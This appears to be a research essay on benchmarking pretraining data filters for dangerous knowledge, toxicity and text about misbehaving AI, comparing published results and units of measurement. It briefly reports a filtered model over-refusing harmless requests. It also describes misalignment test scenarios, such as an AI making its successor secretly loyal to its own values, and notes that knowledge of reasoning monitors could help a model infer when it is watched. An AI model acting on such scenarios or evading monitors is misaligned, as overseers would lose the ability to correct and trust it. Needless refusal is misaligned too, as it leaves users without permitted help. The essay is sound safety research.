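| Treatment of virology | How a large fall appears | What a reader can't see |
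|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | As a success | Lost knowledge that doctors and vaccine developers need |
| Retain domain | As a cost | That part of the fall was the purpose of the filter |
| Left out | Not at all | Any loss in the subject, intended or not |
| Reported separately | As a fall in virology | How much of the fall was intended |

There is a good argument for leaving virology out of the capability tasks. A question about how influenza viruses copy themselves may rely on the same papers as a WMDP question, so a filter that works will almost inevitably lower scores on both. Counting virology as a capability would favor filters that remove too little.

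The argument against leaving out tasks closely related to the forget domain seems stronger to me for measurement, if not for safety policy, because over-removal is most likely there and would go unmeasured.

A filter that removed all of virology would get the same score as one that removed only the dangerous part, if both left ordinary biology intact. Excluding medical genetics is harder to defend, since much of the subject concerns inherited disease.

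Reporting the two subjects separately avoids hiding the loss, and sorting the questions individually would be even better. Reviewers could compare each of the 266 questions with WMDP and set aside only those that require the same knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues' study shows how much can depend on where the filter's boundary is drawn. They sorted viral proteins into nested groups by virus: all viruses, those that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), those that infect humans, pathogens of concern, and influenza A. They then assigned each test protein to exactly one band, such as viruses that infect humans but are not pathogens of concern, and measured the damage in every band.

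Most of the damage to the models' ability to predict protein sequences fell in that band. The filter worked as intended if the forget domain is all viruses, but if the domain is only pathogens of concern, most of the measured effect was collateral removal. Because the scores are reported by band, readers can move the domain's boundary without retraining a model.

Someone still has to choose the boundary for the headline score. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that dual-use knowledge creates gray areas, but they used WMDP as their target rather than trying to resolve them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends keeping any restrictions narrow and using a deliberative process to decide which biological data are dangerous, so that individual developers don't decide alone. Benchmark organizers could follow this advice by settling the boundary before anyone submits a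 filter.

### Four tiers of capability tasks

Grouping tasks by their distance from the forget domain shows both the dilution and the boundary. The tiers below would suit filters for three kinds of hazard. The numbers in brackets are MMLU question counts, and organizers would need to find or write tests for the subjects without numbers.

| Tier | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
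|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Law, history, everyday reasoning, translation | The same | The same |
| Same science | High-school and college biology (454) | High-school and college chemistry (303) | High-school and college computer science (200) |
| Immediately adjacent | Clinical medicine, immunology, sequencing methods | Drug synthesis, pesticide safety | Network administration, secure programming |
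| Contested dual-use | Virology and medical genetics (266), viral vectors | Toxicology and treatment of nerve-agent poisoning | Computer security (100), analysis of malware |

The size of the capability loss in each tier helps to identify its cause. If a filter removes useful text because it resembles dangerous text, the loss should be largest in the contested tier and smaller in tiers further from the dangerous subject. A loss of the same size in every tier suggests a different cause, such as too little remaining text or an unlucky training run. A loss confined to one remote task, such as translation, suggests that the classifier misjudges the kind of text that task depends on.

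If the frontier treated all four tiers as separate measures, almost every filter would be undominated. A workable compromise is to use the two middle tiers as the capability score, require a minimum score on remote tasks, and report scores on the contested tier beside the frontier.

Several existing tests could fill the immediately adjacent tier for biology, including MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and MedQA-USMLE (clinical questions from the US medical licensing exam). Rathi and Radford used both as hazard tests because medicine was their forget domain. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, both would be capability tests once reviewers had removed any questions too close to WMDP.

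Recent work on biological models has put more effort into measuring hazard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a framework for assessing dual-use risk, which fits the hazard axis of a frontier. ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, can be used for both the hazard and capability axes. Maiwald and colleagues used 31 of its viral datasets to measure the forget domain and 186 non-viral datasets to measure the retain domain.

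### Which kinds of test work on small models

A fixed training recipe must use little enough compute to be repeated for every entrant, which usually means training small models. This limits the kinds of test a benchmark can use.

| Kind of test | Smallest models with a useful signal in these studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 8 million parameters | May not reflect what the model can do |
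| Multiple choice | 1.8 billion | Models can guess from the options |
| Free response | 1.8 billion | Needs chat training and a reliable judge |
| Expert or agentic tasks | None tested | Small models would fail with or without a filter |

Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models, even unfiltered, were too weak on question benchmarks to show whether filtering had any effect. Even their 1.8-billion-parameter models needed a training set rich in educational text and extra training on multiple-choice questions to make these benchmarks informative. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss because their model was too small for WMDP.

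Loss also seems to be more sensitive than benchmark scores to damage in the adjacent domain. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop on MMLU biology in their largest models, but in a smaller model, loss on biology papers differed between filters. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different model sizes and filter thresholds.

Most words in a scientific paper are easy to predict without knowing the science, so forgetting a fact changes the average loss only a little. The average could also rise because a few words became extremely hard to predict, so Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens. They found that the increase was spread broadly across biology text. Test papers also need cleaning, because biology papers often contain material from the forget domain. Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove medical documents from their non-medical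 test sets, and then removed individual stray tokens.

Multiple-choice tests have the advantage of matching the usual hazard test in format, but the options can give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reported separate scores for the WMDP biology questions that they had removed as guessable and for those they kept:

| Model | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | 43.20% |
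| Strong/strong | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Strong/weak | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Strong/strong lost 24 points on the guessable questions and fewer than nine on the others. Spotting the most plausible answer apparently takes some familiarity with the subject, and filtering reduces that too. Strong/strong scores lower than strong/weak on the guessable questions but higher on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues screened guessable questions out of their hazard test but used MMLU unchanged. A benchmark should screen its biology questions in the same way, or a difference between two filters might partly reflect how well the models guess.

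In free-response tests, the model has to produce the answer itself. Rathi and Radford asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models common medical questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. They saw no major loss on their control, a set of general instructions with the medical ones removed. Those instructions are far from medicine, so the experiment left open whether the models could still explain ordinary biology. Adding biology questions to test this would have been a small change.

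Expert tasks, such as planning an experiment or analyzing a dataset with software tools, come closest to measuring the abilities scientists would miss. For these tasks, it is also unclear whether a loss still matters when the model can look things up. A test by O'Brien and colleagues could help answer this. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then tested models with and without the abstract in view. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

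This was bad news for safety, but the same design could help measure capability. If the questions came from harmless immunology papers, the closed-book score would show how much capability the filter had removed, and the open-book score would show how much of it a search tool could restore.

### Whether textbook exams miss the important loss

A filter that removes a few percent of the text leaves plenty of copies of textbook facts, but specialist facts may appear in only a handful of papers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on dangerous knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. If they are right, harmless specialist knowledge close to the forget domain should be just as easy to lose, and a college biology exam would barely show the loss.

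Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, raised this concern from a developer's perspective in 2026. Anthropic had looked into filtering out text related to chemical and biological weapons. According to Wei, removing only narrowly relevant text had fairly small effects on what models could do in those areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. More effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen the finished model's inputs and outputs.

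Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but replied that it left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. O'Brien asked how much adjacent knowledge had fallen compared with dangerous knowledge, how sophisticated the filter was, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were textbook-style exams or agentic tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

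O'Brien also pointed to the Deep Ignorance results, in which a simple pipeline brought WMDP scores near chance without notably lowering MMLU biology scores. O'Brien thinks this suggests that a model can lose dangerous capabilities while keeping a college-level understanding of biology. Earlier, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien had described filtering as seemingly effective, with limitations and open questions.

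The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Wei was describing filters strict enough to make a frontier model unhelpful with weapons, while O'Brien was describing a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a test of textbook biology. Wei gave no figures. "Close to guessing" is accurate for cloze scoring, but the filtered models still scored 34% to 37% on the robust multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that overly strict filtering mainly hurt MMLU chemistry and biology, which fits Wei's concern. The threshold they chose caused no significant drop.

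To serve experts, O'Brien proposed training two models. A general one, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a PhD, would serve more than 99% of users. Registered biologists would get a second version with further training on the removed text. The general model would lack some expert knowledge, a loss the proposal treats as acceptable because few people need it. The proposal works only for developers who control access to their models, which rules out open-weight releases.

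Settling the disagreement would take tests from the immediately adjacent and contested tiers, run at several filter thresholds on a model that does well on them when its data is unfiltered. That is expensive, since a $476,000 compute contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* and the unfiltered model still scored only 45% on MMLU. For a benchmark that trains small models, loss on specialist papers is the most practical substitute, although no one has shown that it predicts how useful a larger model would be to an expert.

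## Filters for toxic or misaligned text, where the lost capability may itself serve safety

When a filter removes toxic text (insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit material), the capability loss can also be a safety loss, because recognizing toxicity helps a model avoid it. A model that has rarely seen a slur may not recognize one in a user's request or in its own answer. The same may be true of filters for text about AI systems that misbehave. By contrast, a biology filter that removes too much makes a model less useful to doctors and scientists but not more dangerous, so hazard and capability can go on separate axes.

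### Producing toxicity and recognizing it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured these two abilities separately in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, some on filtered versions of C4, a collection of web pages. Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the filters removed documents above a threshold. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents.

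To measure toxic generation, they gave the models prompts likely to draw out toxic or biased text and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labeled examples and tested it on four sets of statements. The table shows percentage changes from the unfiltered model, with an average over question-answering tests in the last column.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
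|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered toxicity identification by 5.2%. Most of that loss came from the two hardest tests. Accuracy fell by less than two points on Social Bias Frames and Toxigen, but it fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the fourth round of DynaHate, an adversarial test of hate-speech detection. The error rate on that round rose by more than half, even though the model had trained on labeled examples.

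The evidence is weaker at looser thresholds. At 0.5, identification fell about as much as question answering, so the filter may have made the model slightly worse overall. Longpre and colleagues note that the question-answering losses could come from less training text. However, the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and both scores rose, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation.

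Perspective API both filtered the training documents and scored the models' output for toxicity, so a filtered model might have learned to avoid only the kinds of toxicity that this classifier detects. A benchmark should not score output with the same classifier used to filter the training data.

### How later training can reverse the ranking

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should use pretraining to build the ability to identify toxicity, and suppress toxic output afterward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built WMDP.) They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%.

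They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Activation steering finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and are measured using prompts from Toxigen. Loss on ordinary web text measures the damage to general ability.

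| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before treatment, the model trained without 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained with it, but after every treatment it was more toxic. Toxicity tests run right after pretraining would therefore rank the two datasets in the opposite order from tests run after DPO.

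Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. On Toxigen, the weakly steered 4chan model dominates the strongly steered clean model, with lower toxicity and lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts it does not, because its toxicity was higher (20.09 against 13.33). Adding more than 10% 4chan data also made steering less effective.

Li and colleagues explain the result through entanglement. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. If v_i is a unit vector in the direction of concept i, its entanglement is

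E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

A value near 1 means that steering away from concept i also disturbs another concept. In a tiny model built to test this, giving a rare feature more training data lowered its entanglement. In the language models, simple classifiers run on internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average when 4chan text made up 25% of the training data. The improvement was small, but it was most visible in the parts of the model that already detected toxicity best, which are the parts steering uses.

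In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied removing text instead of adding it. Their classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and they trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text scored 0. The filter was strict because they used the higher of two classifiers' scores to catch as much unsafe text as possible.

All their models then received instruction training that included safety examples, followed by fine-tuning on grade-school math problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests a model complied with after the math fine-tuning, and the benchmark average covers nine ordinary capability tests.

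| Pretraining text | Attack success | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The unfiltered model dominates the filtered one, doing better on both capability and hazard. Filtering lowered performance on the capability tests by only 0.1 points, so almost all of the damage was to the hazard score. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether the filtered model was worse at recognizing such material.

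The improvements further down the table came from new text. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also rewrites toxic passages, and reports lower toxicity with most of the meaning intact. Because both methods rewrite text, a benchmark restricted to removing it would have to exclude them.

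### Text about AI that misbehaves

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data includes so much text about AI behaving badly. Their unfiltered baseline started from the pretrained *Deep Ignorance* model. They compared it with a model trained without most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the main-stage data. For other models, they added about 1% synthetic text showing AI systems acting either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

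The hazard test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In a typical scenario, an AI is asked to design its successor, and the misaligned action is to make the successor secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents cover only the scenarios drawn from articles, so the scenarios drawn from textbooks test whether the effect generalizes. The misalignment rates below come from models straight after pretraining, and the capability averages come from the same models after further training.

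| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | Not reported |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Filtering lowered the capability average by about one point, and half of that drop came from a test of spelling and other character-level skills. The MMLU score didn't change. Tice and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat their training runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

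Adding aligned examples throughout training reduced misalignment much further but lowered average capability by about four points. Accuracy on PIQA fell from 66% to 55%, close to chance. Adding the examples only near the end of training lowered the average by about two points, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues call the capability loss minimal and describe MMLU as largely consistent. That seems generous for a six-point drop, which is roughly three times the largest drop from any *Deep Ignorance* filter.

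None of the seven capability tests measured whether the filtered model could recognize AI misbehavior. Tice and colleagues suspect that the model learned little about the considerations involved, because it was trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations. A model meant to monitor other AI systems would need that knowledge.

Here too, the model trained on misaligned examples started out worse than the unfiltered one but had a lower misalignment rate after later training. The model trained on aligned examples kept its advantage. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

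The best time to add aligned examples is less settled. Adding them only at the very end left a misalignment rate of 15.2% after further training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured the attack success rate after math fine-tuning and found benefits from starting in the first fifth of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) continued the work on adding such text. A benchmark that allows added text would need to standardize when that text is added.

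### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why their biology filter made models safer when filters for toxic or harmful text sometimes made them less safe. They distinguished knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, from propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to help with any request. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise, rare knowledge but not propensities, which don't depend on such knowledge. A model may even need to understand a bad behavior to avoid it.

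The claim about knowledge fits their biology results, but the amount of text removed can't explain the difference between the two cases, because their strong filter removed about the same share of the main-stage data as the filter for AI discussion. A more likely explanation is that a model can't work out a specific laboratory fact from unrelated text, whereas novels, history and ordinary arguments contain plenty of hostility and deceit.

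The evidence on propensities supports only a moderate version of the hypothesis. Filtering can clearly weaken a propensity, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to remove one. Removing 39% of C4 halved toxic generation without eliminating it, and removing discussion of AI cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on real photographs still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time, even with no known unsafe images in the training data. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the unsafe rate.

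The 4chan experiment, which kept the amount of clean text constant, is the best evidence that models benefit from seeing bad behavior, but the benefit appeared only after treatment. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with automatically generated prompts. With strong steering, the attack worked on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap of 15 prompts that could be partly chance. Without steering, it worked on at least 80% for both. Maini and colleagues' results also favor exposure, but their largest gains came from text that explained or refused harm, not from the raw harmful text.

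It is also unclear whether the difference comes from what the filters targeted or from how researchers tested the models. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered versions didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. But those models were small and instruction-trained, and they were judged on whether they complied with requests. The biology models were larger, had no instruction training, and were tested with exam questions. A model can comply with a dangerous request and still get the science wrong, in which case filtering would appear to fail on the compliance test and succeed on the exam.

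A better experiment would apply both kinds of filter to the same model, then put the resulting models through the same later training and attacks. The study by Tice and colleagues comes closest because it shares a baseline with the biology filters. Its behavior filter worked moderately well, so the hypothesis looks like a useful generalization about how much filtering can achieve rather than a strict division.

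The distinction doesn't follow subject boundaries either. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may still be worthwhile to filter detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model infer when someone is watching. Such a filter targets knowledge, even though the subject is AI misbehavior.

### Detection and refusal tasks to add

A benchmark for behavior filters needs tests of recognition and refusal as well as ordinary capability:

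| Ability | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic text | DynaHate and Toxigen, reported separately |
| Recognizing misbehavior by an AI | Labeled records of honest and deceptive behavior, which organizers would have to assemble |
| Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench |
| Answering harmless requests that sound harmful | PHTest |
| Answering ordinary requests | A sample of everyday instructions |

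The last two are necessary because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in their introduction, but in their results they report no such increase on 300 requests from PHTest, which are harmless but can sound dangerous. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) later found that the model Maini and colleagues released refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design a diaper advertisement. Neither request sounds dangerous, so PHTest alone might miss this kind of failure.

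Organizers should run the refusal tests after a fixed course of safety training and again after harmless fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues found that an ordinary model and their safest models all had attack success rates near zero after safety training, and differed greatly only after fine-tuning on math problems. They also released a test of whether a model straight out of pretraining will complete a harmful passage. This test takes fewer resources to run, but the 4chan results show why it can't replace the later ones.

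### When to use a third axis

If recognizing toxicity matters only because it helps a model behave well, it doesn't need its own axis. Organizers can measure hazard after safety training, when poor recognition should show up as worse behavior, so adding a recognition axis would count the same loss twice.

A third axis, toxicity identification, is justified when people will use the model to detect harmful content, for example to moderate a forum. Among the C4 filters, the one with a threshold of 0.95 dominates using no filter on toxic generation and question answering, because generation is the same and question answering is 0.2% better. On generation and identification, using no filter dominates. On all three measures, neither dominates, so the choice depends on what the model is for. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but larger ones in the same directions would create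 the same conflict.

How well a model recognizes toxic or misaligned text can also serve as a warning sign when a benchmark lacks the resources to run safety training on every model. The benchmark should then report recognition beside the frontier, because no one has shown how closely it predicts a model's behavior after safety training.

### Why knowledge and behavior filters need separate frontiers

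Pooling biology and toxicity filters would put hazard scores that aren't comparable on one axis. A ten-point fall in WMDP accuracy isn't the same reduction in danger as a ten-point fall in attack success. Keeping the scores separate wouldn't help much, because a biology filter that leaves toxicity unchanged and a toxicity filter could hardly ever dominate each other.

Damage to general ability can also improve a knowledge filter's hazard score while worsening a behavior filter's. A model that knows nothing would look as safe as possible on WMDP, but on the two-option misalignment scenarios it would choose the bad action about half the time and look worse than the unfiltered model, which chooses it 45% of the time.

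Removing text is the intervention under test for dangerous knowledge, but the strongest results for behavior came from adding text. A frontier containing only filters would therefore leave out the behavior interventions a developer should probably consider first. Organizers could give behavior interventions a separate track that allows added or rewritten text, with the total amount of training held fixed.

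Each track should still include the other's hazard test as a check. A biology filter might remove medical discussions of self-harm or poisoning that help a model recognize dangerous requests, and neither WMDP nor a biology exam would measure that loss.

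## Units for hazard removed and capability lost

Chen and colleagues' filter lowered their model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. This drop can be reported as 2.9 percentage points, 8.6% of the original score, or a third of the model's original margin above guessing. All three figures are correct, and the summary at the top of their post gives the largest. The choice of unit affects how good a trade looks. It can't change which filters are on the frontier when each axis is a single test, but it can when a benchmark averages several tests.

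Filtering studies use four main units. In the formulas below, a is accuracy, g is the accuracy of random guessing, P is perplexity and C is training compute. The subscripts u and f stand for the unfiltered and filtered models.

| Unit | Formula | Value if filtering changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | a_u − a_f | 0 |
| Chance-corrected score | (a_f − g) / (a_u − g) | 1 |
| Perplexity-ratio score | 2 − P_f / P_u | 1 |
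| Effective compute, as a share of actual compute | C_eff / C | 1 |

### Anthropic's filtering study

The chance-corrected and perplexity-ratio scores both come from the study by Chen and colleagues, who wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's pretraining data. They count six classification methods, some of them variants of one another:

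- A small language model, fine-tuned on labeled documents.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of what counts as harmful. They also tried a second description with a different focus.
- A "canary" model specialized in harmful text, either by fine-tuning or by examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably harmful.
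- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words.
- A list of names of dangerous things, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it.

They tested these on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote: harmless answers to MMLU questions, and harmful answers to WMDP questions, which came from a version of the model without refusals. They measured F1, which combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Prompted Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

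Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues built three filters around the fine-tuned model. The first used the model alone, the second also used the list of names in parallel to flag more documents, and the third used a prompted Sonnet as a second step after the model. They then trained pairs of models at several filter thresholds, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of examples.

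The filter that included Sonnet did worst, and its models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained without filtering. The list of names added no consistent benefit, so the final filter used only the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why removing text should raise a hazard score, and some of that rise may be chance. Whatever the cause, the F1 ranking predicted the trained models' results poorly.

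They measured harmless capabilities with five evaluations: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they call natural science. They compared the three filters on natural science because strict filtering reduced it most. Mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. They found no significant drop on any of the five evaluations at 0.939, their final threshold.

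### From 2.9 points to 33%

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% chance level and the filtered one 5.8, so the chance-corrected score is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

and the filter removed the other 33%. The formula follows from a simple picture of how a model takes a test. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (a − g)/(1 − g). Dividing the filtered model's k by the unfiltered model's cancels the 1 − g and leaves the chance-corrected score. On this picture, Chen and colleagues' model went from knowing 11.6% of the answers to knowing 7.7%.

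Both accuracies carry a stated error of ±0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the error in the drop is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. For the ratio, the proportional errors combine:

0.67 × √((0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The headline figure is therefore 33% ± 5.5 points. Chen and colleagues don't say what the ±0.4 represents. If it is one standard error, a 95% interval runs from about 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%. Either way, the filter clearly lowered the score, but the reduction could easily be a quarter or two fifths rather than a third.

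The ±0.4 also looks small for a test of this size. WMDP has 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 34% a standard error of about 1.2 points. The stated error probably measures something narrower, such as variation between repeated evaluations. Testing both models on the same questions removes some of the question-choice error from the comparison, but how much depends on how often the two models get the same questions right.

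Chance correction becomes unreliable when the unfiltered model scores close to chance. Suppose a weaker model's accuracy had fallen from 28% to 27%, with the same errors of 0.4. The reduction would again be 33%, but its error would be 16 points. A benchmark that uses small trained models will often have this problem.

The ratio also doesn't show how much knowledge is left, so someone worried about misuse would want to know the filtered model's score. A filter that takes a strong model from 85% to 65% removes a third of its above-chance score, the same fraction as Chen and colleagues' filter, but the model still answers most of the questions correctly.

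Percentage points show the change in actual scores, but a point on one test isn't comparable with a point on another. For the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, a ten-point fall would be 21% of its above-chance score on LAMBADA, 38% on PIQA and 50% on MMLU.

### The same correction applied to Deep Ignorance

The figures in the table come from applying the chance-corrected formula to EleutherAI's published scores. Each figure is the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that the filtered model lost.

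| Filter (main/final stage) | Hazard removed, multiple choice | Hazard removed, cloze | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-weak/extra-weak | 28% | 61% | 4.0% |
| Weak/strong | 35% | 98% | 8.8% |
| Weak/weak | 43% | 93% | 5.1% |
| Strong/weak | 50% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Strong/strong | 42% | 105% | 8.6% |

Strong/strong's loss of 1.71 points on MMLU is nearly 9% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Because that model scored only 45%, "less than two points" seems to understate the loss. Expressing the loss as a percentage doesn't make it more certain, since the 1.71 points could still be partly noise.

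The 105% figure is impossible as a share of knowledge. It arises because strong/strong scored 24.44% on cloze, slightly below chance, so the formula counts its knowledge as negative. Benchmarks should report such values unchanged, because capping them at 100% would hide how much noise there is in scores near chance.

Strong/weak removed 50% of the hazard on one version of the test and 84% on the other. Much of this gap may come from assuming a floor of 25%, which is right only for a model that guesses at random. The three larger models that O'Brien and colleagues used to screen out guessable questions answered 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the full biology test correctly when shown only the answer options.

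These figures also give a floor for scores on the 868 questions left after screening. The best guesser, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 696 questions correctly in total. These included all 405 discarded questions, so it got 291 of the 868 right, or 33.5%. The other two guessers got 28.7% and 26.8%. Strong/weak scored 33.99% on the same 868 questions when given the question text.

If strong/weak could guess as well as Llama 3.3 70B, its score would be almost entirely guesswork. Using 33.5% in the formula instead of 25% raises the calculated hazard removed from 50% to 95%. A model a tenth the size probably guesses less well, so the true figure is likely between the two. Benchmark organizers could resolve this with little compute by running every model on the options alone and publishing that score next to the ordinary one.

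The formula also misrepresents partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but has to guess between the other two will score 50% on average. The formula would count a third of the answers as fully known, although the model has only partial knowledge of each.

Chance correction can change the order of the filters when scores are averaged across tests, though not on a single test. One point is 5.6% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice hazard test and 8.8% on cloze, so averaging corrected scores gives cloze more weight. In percentage points, strong/weak had a slightly lower average hazard score than weak/weak. After correction, weak/weak removes an average of 68.2% of the above-chance hazard score and strong/weak removes 67.2%, so strong/weak no longer dominates weak/weak, which joins strong/strong and strong/weak on the frontier. Organizers should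 therefore state whether they correct scores before or after averaging.

### Loss and the perplexity ratio

Chen and colleagues used perplexity for prose and code, where there are no answers to mark. Their perplexity-ratio score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's. If filtering raises perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the ratio is 1.05 and the score is 0.95.

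Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two losses:

score = 2 − e^(L_f − L_u) ≈ 1 − (L_f − L_u) for small differences

A score of 0.95 therefore means loss rose by about 0.05. Subtracting from 2 only reverses the scale so that higher is better.

The perplexity-ratio score, like the chance-corrected one, equals 1 when nothing has changed. But it reaches 0 when perplexity doubles, whereas the chance-corrected score reaches 0 when the model is guessing. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. If the unfiltered model's perplexity were 10, the guessing model would score −4,998. So a perplexity-ratio score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model kept 95% of its ability.

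Loss has another problem as a measure of knowledge, however a benchmark scales it. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss depends on the probability of the correct token but not on how that token ranks against the others. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 0.4 and a wrong word 0.5, while another gives the right word 0.3 and no other word more than 0.1. The first model has the lower loss, but if each model writes its most probable word, only the second gets it right. Yue and colleagues propose measuring how often the correct token is among the model's top few predictions, which a benchmark could compute from the same test run.

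Style can also affect loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) warns that a model may predict scientific papers better partly because it has learned their section headings, citation patterns and LaTeX markup. A filter that removes many papers could raise the loss on biology articles for the same reason, even if the model has lost little knowledge of biology. Measuring loss on papers from a distant field, such as astronomy, would help separate the two effects.

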